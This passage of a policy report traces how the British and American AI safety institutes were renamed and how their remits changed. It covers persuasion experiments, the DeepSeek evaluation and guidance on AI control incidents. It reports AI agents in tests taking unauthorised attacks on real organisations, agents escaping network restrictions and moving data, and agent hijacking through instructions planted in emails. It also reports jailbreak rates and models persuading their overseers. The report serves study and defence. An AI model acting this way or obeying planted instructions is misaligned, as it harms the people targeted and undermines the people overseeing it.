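Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the wide range of harms it had promised to deal with through the institute. He also wanted someone to study AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

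Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He was most worried about training data, the text and images a model learns from. He told UKTN that if the government stopped asking what data went into AI models, it would leave that choice to the largest internet platforms.

His worry was partly justified. In 2023, DSIT had suggested that the institute might develop ways to search training data for bias. The institute still studies training data, but to answer other questions. In October 2025 it published research on how attackers can sabotage a model by planting material in its training data, and a year later it tested whether removing material about dangerous biology from the data makes an open model safer.

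The DSIT spokesperson told Full Fact that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". This contradicts DSIT's 2023 paper, which listed bias under "Evaluation priorities", but it is much closer to the truth about the work the institute did. Its blog lists about 25 posts from before the renaming, and none of their titles or summaries mentions bias.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, made a similar claim in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*: "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". The early publications mostly support this. The first technical results on the institute's blog, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, AI agents and safeguards, but not social harms. Security was the institute's main focus but not its only one, since it also published figures on career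 advice while Hogarth was chair.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the technology industry, doubted that the security work itself would be good enough. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), warned that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead to AI systems being approved before they were ready for military use. She pointed out that frontier models have weaknesses and that adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She wanted independent evaluators, insulated from industry partnerships.

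The press release on the new name illustrates her point about partnerships. In it, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. The institute has since deepened its own partnership with Google DeepMind and begun one with Microsoft. It needs such partnerships because it cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

The institute has so far reported ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, and in 2026 it published unflattering findings about named models. These results are stronger evidence against the criticism that its work is superficial than against the criticism that it depends on companies for access. A company that disliked its results could still refuse access next time.

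Kyle also appealed to public opinion. He wrote that the renaming brought the institute "into line with public expectations" and said in Munich that it matched what "most people would expect", but he cited no survey on either occasion. The institute does poll the public on other matters. In one survey of more than a thousand people, most respondents in Britain agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it is not human. These answers suggest that people's concerns extend beyond weapons and crime to how chatbots treat ordinary users, but they do not establish what people expect of a government institute.

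Birtwistle made the opposite prediction about public opinion. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn people against the technology. Unlike Kyle, he gave examples, but neither man cited a survey.

### What the institute published next

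The best statement of the institute's new remit came ten weeks after Kyle's letter. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, it listed six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, mainly chemistry and biology
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems, including loss of control
- societal resilience
- human influence, meaning persuasion, deception and emotional attachment

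After taking the word "security" into its name, the institute left bias off its research agenda, as Kyle had promised. But the agenda's last two areas cover social harms, and societal resilience was new that year. Under that heading, the institute planned to track how people and businesses use AI and to look for problems such as overreliance, labour market disruption and threats to health from unreliable answers. Such answers could cause accidents, for example if a chatbot told a nurse the wrong dose.

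The institute has done less about them than about attacks. Its work on society includes an analysis of 177,000 tools used by AI agents and a pilot study, published in February 2026 with the government's Future of Work Unit, on whether AI makes workers more productive. In April 2025 it announced 20 grants for research on strengthening society against AI risks, from a programme that had offered up to £200,000 each. None of its posts up to late October 2026 appears to be about medical errors.

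The new criminal misuse team first tested whether models would help with crimes. Researchers worked with other parts of government to write requests, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. They reworded the requests many times and put them to a range of models. Another model then graded each answer as a refusal, insubstantial help or substantial help. The institute acknowledged that the test covered only text and single questions, whereas a real fraudster can keep asking. In early 2026 it published a method for testing models in three more complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

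The fullest account of its results is the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Most of it concerns the dangers Kyle had named:

| Subject | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% success in early 2024 | 50% success |
| Open-ended biology questions | Below experts with doctorates in 2022 | Up to 60% above them |
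| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% success in early 2023 | Over 60% success for two models |
| Expert time needed to break safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours, for a different model released six months later |

The institute also tested whether AI helps people who have no scientific training. Novices using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with novices who had only the internet. This comparison is more informative than an exam score because it measures how much the model helps a person who might misuse it.

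Loss of control has become more prominent in the institute's work since then. During a routine cybersecurity test in 2026, the institute discovered that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It disclosed the incident, tightened its security and, in October, published an investigation of why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted an attack through the software supply chain. In September it had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

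The institute's grants support the same conclusion. The Alignment Project, which it runs with a coalition of partners, funds research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 projects and £27 million in total funding, including money from the partners. Kyle had not mentioned the institute's overall budget in his letter or his Munich speech.

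The published work probably understates how much the institute does on weapons and national security. The institute says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims, and it left the details of its dual-use science out of the research agenda. Social research is also much easier to publish than research on pathogens, so the mix of topics on the institute's blog is a poor guide to how its staff spend their time.

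### The persuasion experiments

The largest study of a social harm to appear after the renaming was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which examined how far chatbots can change people's political opinions and what makes them more persuasive. The team, which included Summerfield, came from the institute and four universities. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?*, *Science* published the study in December 2025.

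The researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Each conversation followed the same steps:

1. The participant rated how far they agreed with a political statement, from 0 to 100.
2. They discussed it with a model whose instructions were to win them over, using one of eight strategies chosen at random.
3. After between two and ten exchanges, the participant rated the statement again.
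4. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had not had a persuasive conversation.

On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points out of 100. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers then compared the things that might make a model more persuasive.

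| Change to the model | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.50 |
| Open models that used a second model to pick the most persuasive reply | 2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.43 |

Post-training is the training a developer gives a model after its main training run. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Post-training also raised Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o. Governments therefore cannot assume that only the largest companies will have persuasive AI.

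Packing the conversation with information made the model more persuasive here, and each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. Personalising messages, a common fear about AI in politics, hardly helped. Neither did some well-known techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, which did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

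Many of the claims were wrong. The researchers judged 81% of 466,769 claims to be accurate, using an AI model whose ratings they had checked against those of professional fact-checkers. Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining all the most persuasive features would have an effect of 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

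The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but was no more convincing. A plausible explanation for the falsehoods is that a model asked for ever more facts runs out of accurate ones.

The study's main weakness is its setting. The participants were paid, and they talked about politics for nine minutes on average. Few people may choose to have a long, fact-heavy argument with a chatbot about housing policy outside an experiment, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Their figures therefore measure the effect AI can have on willing listeners, which is probably larger than its effect on the average voter.

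A related study from the institute gives some support to that caution. Researchers surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments, people who researched political issues with a chatbot were about as well informed afterwards as people who searched the internet. Using chatbots to persuade people evidently poses a different risk from using them to answer questions.

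The persuasion study had predicted that AI might beat even the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations. AI beat members of the public by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

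The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers slowed the AI to human typing speed and limited it to messages of human length. Without these limits, it wrote nearly 300 words at a time, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. In a final experiment with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

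The objection about artificial settings also applies less to fundraising, because the participants gave up real money. But they were still in an experiment and had agreed to have the conversation.

The timing matters for Kyle's claim because the researchers began collecting data for the first study on 4 December 2024, ten weeks before the renaming, and finished in May 2025. That study alone might show only that the institute completed what it had started. The 2026 study is better evidence that persuasion remained part of the institute's work after the renaming.

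Persuasion may have stayed in the institute's remit because it can count as a security risk. The 2026 paper mentions scams, covert influence campaigns and AI systems that might persuade their human overseers to make bad decisions. Bias is harder to describe as a security risk because it usually has no attacker and no single dramatic event. It can also go unnoticed by the person it affects, such as the teenager who never considers becoming a diplomat.

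### Emotional reliance on chatbots

That explanation fits the UK AI Security Institute's research on companionship less well, since lonely people who talk to chatbots pose little threat to the state. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute found that 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day.

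Researchers also studied how people react to losing access to an AI companion. They followed a Reddit forum about Character.AI, a service that offers AI characters to talk to, during several outages. During one outage, the number of posts per hour rose to more than 30 times the usual level. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or poor sleep, which the researchers compared to withdrawal symptoms. People who post during an outage are likely to be the most attached users, so the study shows that some people are strongly dependent on their companions, but not how many.

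Controlled trials can better show whether the chatbot causes the dependence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,534 people over time. The trials adjusted a model's internal workings to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking, and found that the effects on people depended on both the strength of that behaviour (the dose) and their exposure to it.

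The institute still studies this subject. It is funding research on the design of AI companions, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant*. In April 2026 it published a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and in June it published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

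It was therefore following the plan of February 2024, which had put psychological effects and people's beliefs ahead of bias. Kyle's letter mentioned neither psychological effects nor beliefs, but the institute already had the people and methods to study them, and its new remit was broad enough for the work to continue.

### Labels for the British institute

Kyle's claim that the work "won't change" was roughly right about loss of control, the psychological research and the dangers he named. It was least accurate about crime, where the institute's work grew. On bias, he made permanent a decision the institute had already partly made. None of the titles or summaries of the institute's roughly 70 posts between the renaming and late October 2026 mentions bias.

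Bias gets the label "handed to another body" because Kyle named his own department as responsible for it. Freedom of speech does not get that label because neither of the programmes he named deals with it. Environmental harm is also outside the institute's scope. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* distinguishes the social effects the institute studies from "more diffuse economic or environmental effects".

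| Risk | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Studied | In the remit of 2023 and in Kyle's letter |
| Cyberattack | Studied | In the remit of 2023 and in Kyle's letter |
| Fraud and other crime | Studied | The 2023 remit named only cybercrime; a dedicated team since 2025 |
| Images of child sexual abuse | Studied | Added in 2025 |
| Loss of control | Studied | Kept by Kyle, with more published work in 2026 |
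| Political persuasion and misinformation | Studied | Absent from Kyle's letter, but the subject of large experiments |
| Emotional dependence | Studied | Absent from Kyle's letter, but the subject of surveys and trials |
| Privacy | Studied | Absent from Kyle's letter; a joint exercise in 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information |
| Effects on jobs | Studied | On the research agenda, with one pilot study of productivity |
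| Accidental harm from wrong answers | Studied | On the research agenda, with little published so far |
| Bias and discrimination | Handed to another body | Sent to DSIT, without a budget or a named tester |
| Freedom of speech | Excluded in writing | Kyle's letter |
| Environmental harm | Excluded in writing | The *Frontier AI Trends Report* |

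## The United States drops the word safety from its institute

### The founding vision

On 3 June 2025, less than four months after Kyle spoke in Munich, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kyle had said that the British institute's work would stay the same, but Lutnick called the US change a reform and gave the institute a new list of tasks.

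The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. It grew out of President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which singled out models that could seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health and safety. The order's examples were models that help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception, so American policy included loss of control from the beginning.

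According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the institute published a strategic vision in May 2024 with two principles: the benefits of AI depend on safety, and safety depends on science. Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, said at the time, "Safety fosters innovation." Both secretaries wanted innovation, so we learn more from Lutnick's removal of "safety" from the name than from his addition of "innovation".

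The institute also addressed social harms, at least in writing. Outside researchers in its consortium signed a cooperative research agreement, and the original version strongly encouraged them to find and fix discriminatory behaviour in AI models related to gender, race, age or economic inequality, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

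### New instructions for research partners

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required officials to review the policies made under Biden's order, remove those that hindered innovation, and write a national AI plan within 180 days. He also wanted AI systems to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Neither order abolished the institute, but the revocation removed the policy that had set out its purpose.

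In early March, NIST sent the consortium's members a revised agreement. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". This account comes from *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science* (2025) by Genevieve Smith, who runs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, and relied on a report in the magazine Wired.

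Biometric Update describes a more drastic change, in which partners were told to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. A researcher can still test whether a model helps with cyberattacks after "AI safety" is removed from a list of skills, but an instruction to rewrite objectives would affect the research itself. Both accounts are second-hand, and Smith's more limited version is safer to rely on.

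NIST had previously asked its partners for work on discrimination and now asked for work on ideological bias. In April, *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that Trump's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. NIST's later plans for a consortium reflect similar priorities. It announced in 2026 that members would focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with six groups working on measurement and evaluation.

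### Lutnick's six tasks

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is the closest thing CAISI has to a founding remit. It contains six tasks:

1. Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
2. Make voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests for capabilities that could endanger the country. The focus is on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.
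3. Assess what American and adversary systems can do, how far people are adopting foreign systems, and the state of international competition in AI.
4. Look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and other covert behaviour.
5. Develop testing methods and carry out tests with other agencies, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence services.
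6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

The tests for cyberattack and weapons risks continue the testing Biden's order called for. CAISI still depends on voluntary agreements, so a developer can refuse to take part. Because CAISI's own tests are unclassified, the agencies in the fifth task presumably do the most sensitive weapons work.

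Assessing foreign systems is a much larger part of the institute's remit than before. These systems could contain a backdoor, which is a hidden feature that makes a system misbehave when somebody gives it a particular signal. If an American hospital managed its records with a foreign model that had a backdoor, a hostile government might be able to steal the records. Counting how many organisations use foreign models helps officials judge how much damage such a flaw could do. The state of international competition is a different sort of subject, because a country can fall behind in AI without anyone being hurt.

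CAISI's task of opposing foreign regulation involves no assessment and conflicts with its other tasks. Suppose CAISI found that an American model gave useful help with a chemical weapon. European regulators could cite that result to support stricter rules, which CAISI is supposed to argue against. This gives CAISI's managers a reason to prefer that its scientists not find such a result, though it does not prove that the scientists would hide one.

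The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the institute's old name. Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had gone on "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He then promised that AI systems would remain secure by American national security standards. It is hard to tell which limits he meant, because the institute had depended on voluntary cooperation and could not stop a company from releasing a model.

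The centre has since changed its name again, from CAISI to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Super intelligence* says the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications because of Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. This second renaming did not change the centre's six written tasks, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

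### What counts as demonstrable

Testers can demonstrate a cyber risk fairly directly by giving a model software with a known flaw and seeing whether it can break in. They cannot do the same for an AI system that might escape human control in three years, because it does not exist yet.

On a strict reading, "demonstrable" therefore limits CAISI to dangers that others have already shown. This would be an odd rule for a testing body, because one purpose of testing is to discover dangers that nobody has shown yet.

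A looser reading would cover any risk that a test could reveal, including a model's attempts to deceive its testers. Lutnick's examples support this reading. Nobody can fully demonstrate an AI-assisted biological attack without carrying one out, so testers measure steps towards it, such as whether a novice can write a workable laboratory procedure. The British institute similarly measured simplified steps towards self-replication. Partial evidence should be enough for assessing loss of control if it is enough for biosecurity.

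Biden had named loss of control alongside weapons and cyberattack. Lutnick kept the other two but left out loss of control. The words "such as" leave his list open, so he did not exclude it, but the omission is more significant than it would be in a document written from scratch.

His choice of word is defensible because CAISI is small, and an evaluator who investigates every imaginable danger may have too little time for the ones that criminals are already exploiting. But a new test takes time to build, so a centre that waits for a danger to be demonstrated may still be designing its test when the next model comes out.

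CAISI's tests leave out unequal treatment because they are restricted to national security. The word "demonstrable" does not explain the omission, since bias is easy to demonstrate, as the British career test showed.

### The AI Action Plan and the risk framework

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, asked NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework so that it no longer mentions climate change, misinformation, or diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The framework, first published in 2023, is a voluntary guide that helps organisations identify and manage the risks of the AI they build or use. Companies could still study the removed subjects, but those that use the framework as a checklist would be less likely to.

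CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, one of the three topics NIST is supposed to delete from it. NIST's 2024 companion guide to generative AI does discuss misinformation, so the plan's drafters may have had that guide in mind. The deletions do not include privacy or harmful bias, both of which the framework covers, so NIST could follow the instruction exactly and still advise companies to check whether their systems treat people unequally.

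NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework. Its list of recent AI announcements includes guidance on the statistics of model evaluation, on monitoring systems after release and on handling incidents, but no new version. The change remains a proposal, though an organisation that wants federal contracts may already have adjusted to it.

Under the plan, CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and to study whether Chinese frontier models censor content or agree with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Lutnick's statement had not included measuring a model's political opinions, though "malign foreign influence" might cover it.

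The White House plan still gave some attention to social effects. It asked the Labor Department, which already collects employment statistics, to set up a research hub that would repeatedly collect and analyse data on AI's effects on jobs.

### Control returns by another route

Parts of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* suggest that Washington was still interested in the risk of AI going wrong by itself. One heading is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Control means keeping a system within the limits people set for it, and robustness means that it keeps working properly under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The White House wanted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on all three with help from CAISI.

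This investment is one of fifteen headings in the first of the plan's three parts, and the first heading is about removing red tape. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, overstates the investment's importance by placing it "at the heart" of the plan. But the plan did commit the administration to research on a problem that Lutnick had left unnamed seven weeks earlier.

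The White House also asked NIST, including CAISI, to work with industry on responding to AI incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the passage, which covers what happens "if systems fail", with or without an attacker, and how to limit the damage to critical services. In May 2026 more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on the subject, and Peter Cihon of CAISI was one of the presenters. The resulting report covers harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" as well as attacks on AI systems, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). A chatbot that gives a nurse the wrong dose has malfunctioned, so the work again included accidents.

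In October, the centre, the National Security Agency and other agencies also addressed loss of control, publishing ten practices for handling what they call "SI control incidents". NSA (2026) defines these as cases in which AI agents take significant actions in the real world "outside of the user's intent". Its examples are agents that get round restrictions on network access, move sensitive data without permission, or exploit a weakness to break into a system.

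This definition is broader than loss of control in one respect, because it includes agents that an operator might stop within minutes. It still covers the early stages of loss of control. The agencies advise organisations on how to prepare for, contain and report incidents, with particular attention to those that occur during testing. They do not estimate how often incidents happen or how severe they could become.

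By then the risk was plainly demonstrable, because the British institute had already disclosed that its own test agents had acted against real organisations without permission. The centre could work on loss of control without a change to its remit, which supports the looser reading of Lutnick's word "demonstrable". But the guidance came after the incidents, which shows the drawback of waiting until a risk can be demonstrated.

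### Two meanings of bias

On the day the action plan came out, Trump also signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". In it, he defined "unbiased AI" and told the Office of Management and Budget to advise agencies on checking for it before they buy a model, according to FedScoop. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the order's two tests as "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. A senior official told reporters that DEI was the "main" target.

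Under the old partner agreement, a model was biased if it treated groups of people unequally, whereas under the order it is biased if it slants its answers towards a political view. Vance had used the word in the second sense in Paris.

The two kinds of bias need different tests. Smith and her colleagues gave ChatGPT text in ten varieties of English. Its replies to varieties other than standard American and British English showed 9% less comprehension, 15% more condescension and 25% more demeaning content. Somebody who writes in African American or Indian English could therefore get worse help from a public benefits chatbot. An official who tested the chatbot for political neutrality by asking about abortion or gun control would probably not notice this difference.

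Smith argues that calling fairness research "ideological" is itself political. Her objection is strong when a model simply performs poorly, since no political party benefits when a chatbot misunderstands its users. It is weaker when a developer adjusts a model to correct a stereotype, because the correction can introduce falsehoods, as in Vance's example of a black George Washington.

The two standards sometimes agree. In another study, Smith's team asked image generators for pictures of financial analysts, and only 16% of the images included women, who hold 43.9% of those jobs in the United States. The pictures are both unfair to women and inaccurate, so a model that produced them would do badly at truth-seeking if anyone applied that test to images of occupations.

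The order covers only models that federal agencies buy, but large developers usually sell much the same model to everyone. CAISI has a small part in this process. According to NIST, it agreed to support AI evaluations at the procurement stage for USAi, a federal AI service, although the announcement does not mention political slant.

### Same mission or new priorities?

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed Lutnick's announcement as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him praising the focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of American and foreign models. The trade publication MeriTalk also took Lutnick to mean that the institute would not abandon safety concerns after the rebranding.

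Paulo Carvao, writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, disagreed. The day after the announcement, Carvao (2025) wrote that the emphasis was moving from safety to "secure innovation" and called Lutnick's language on standards "somewhat contradictory". A month later he described the new name as a mark of "a deeper change in national priorities", from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

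Carson had a practical reason to stress continuity, because in the same statement he asked lawmakers to give the centre enough money and authority, and Republicans were more likely to fund a body that their own administration had just endorsed. He was still right about cyberattacks and weapons, which both Biden and Lutnick made central to the testing. Carvao's reading fits the rest of the remit better, since it dropped discrimination, added foreign competition and gave the centre a duty to defend American industry abroad. Carvao overstates the change only on long-term risk, because the action plan and the later work on incidents kept more of that concern than Lutnick's statement suggested.

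Congress may give the centre a third name. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The new name would be closer to that of the British institute.

### Staff and money

The institute was in trouble before Lutnick renamed it. Its director left in February 2025, and its staff did not go to the Paris summit. That month NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the cuts would leave the institute "gutted". NIST was reportedly preparing to lay off 497 people across the agency, including 74 postdoctoral researchers. Many of the 497 jobs were in its semiconductor programme, so the total does not show how many people the institute lost.

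Lutnick had sounded supportive of NIST at his confirmation hearing, where he said that it had "some of the greatest scientists in the world" and that they understood AI (Fortune, 2025). His decision to rename the institute rather than let it close is consistent with that.

The centre is still short of money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" for everything the centre has to do and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also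 withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre may hire.

The centre's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how particular AI systems performed. It has kept publishing general guidance, including a draft on how to measure the extra ability that AI gives its users.

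The White House has also become more involved in the centre's daily work. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

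ABC News reported that some critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being nearer the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but now that the model reports have stopped coming out, outsiders have little means of checking whether findings have been altered or muted.

### Labels for the American centre

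The labels below are based on Lutnick's statement, the action plan and the work published since. Misinformation and climate change are not labelled "excluded in writing" because the White House asked NIST to remove them from a guide for other organisations but did not forbid the centre from studying them.

| Risk | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Studied | Named in Lutnick's statement |
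| Biological and chemical weapons | Studied | Named in Lutnick's statement |
| Backdoors and foreign influence | Studied | Named in Lutnick's statement, for adversaries' systems |
| Loss of control | Studied | Absent from the statement; guidance on control incidents in October 2026 |
| Accidental harm | Studied | Absent from the statement; part of the work on incidents in 2026 |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Not mentioned | In the original partner agreement, but not in Lutnick's statement |
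| Political slant in American models | Handed to another body | The budget office and the agencies that buy AI |
| Political slant in Chinese models | Studied | Assigned to CAISI in the action plan |
| Misinformation from domestic sources | Not mentioned | The action plan would also remove misinformation from the risk framework |
| Privacy | Not mentioned | Absent from Lutnick's statement |
| Effects on jobs | Handed to another body | The Labor Department, under the action plan |
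| Environmental harm | Not mentioned | A House bill would have NIST improve the measurement of data centres' energy and water use |

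## What the American centre tested after the change

### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two months earlier, the White House had asked in its action plan for public evaluations of Chinese frontier models, so this is the best example of an assessment that the new remit produced.

The centre compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions for scoring different models in the same way. Some were public, and the centre had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

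| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than V3.1 |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less, on average, for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, and American models answered 8% |
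| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as American models |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

Lutnick had also told the centre to look for backdoors in adversaries' systems. The announcement includes no results on backdoors, so readers cannot tell whether the centre looked and found none or did not look.

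The centre counted DeepSeek's weakness at cyber tasks as a shortcoming because it was measuring performance. But many of the skills a model needs to find flaws in software are also useful for attacking it, so a weaker model is safer in that respect. The American models' higher scores can therefore be evidence of greater risk as well as better technology.

### How the centre measured each result

For capability, the centre gave every model the same tasks and counted how many it solved. The other results need more explanation.

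Agent hijacking is an attack on an AI system that acts for somebody. For example, an agent sorting a manager's email might open a message with hidden instructions to send the manager's passwords to a stranger, and obey the message instead of the manager. In earlier experiments, NIST staff had tested for this with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. The agent gets tools and an ordinary task, and the testers plant malicious instructions in the material it has to read. In the DeepSeek tests, also run in a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

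The announcement gives only a ratio, "twelve times", and not the rates behind it, which could be 1% and 12% or 8% and 96%. A company deciding whether to let an agent read its email would react very differently to those two pairs.

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that a model answers it when it would normally refuse. The centre applied a common jailbreaking technique to openly malicious requests and counted how many the models answered. According to the announcement, R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

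The test of political narratives used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives in 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for American models. On 190 questions, 12% is about 23 answers and 3% is about 6, so "four times as many" is correct but reflects a difference of about 17 answers. The difference in English was much smaller.

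The centre measured how much a user would have to spend to get a given standard of work. It compared the best DeepSeek model with GPT-5 mini, Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported. On average across 13 performance benchmarks, GPT-5 mini did about as well for 65 cents as the DeepSeek model did for $1.00, though DeepSeek could be cheaper for a particular kind of work.

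### Objections to the comparison

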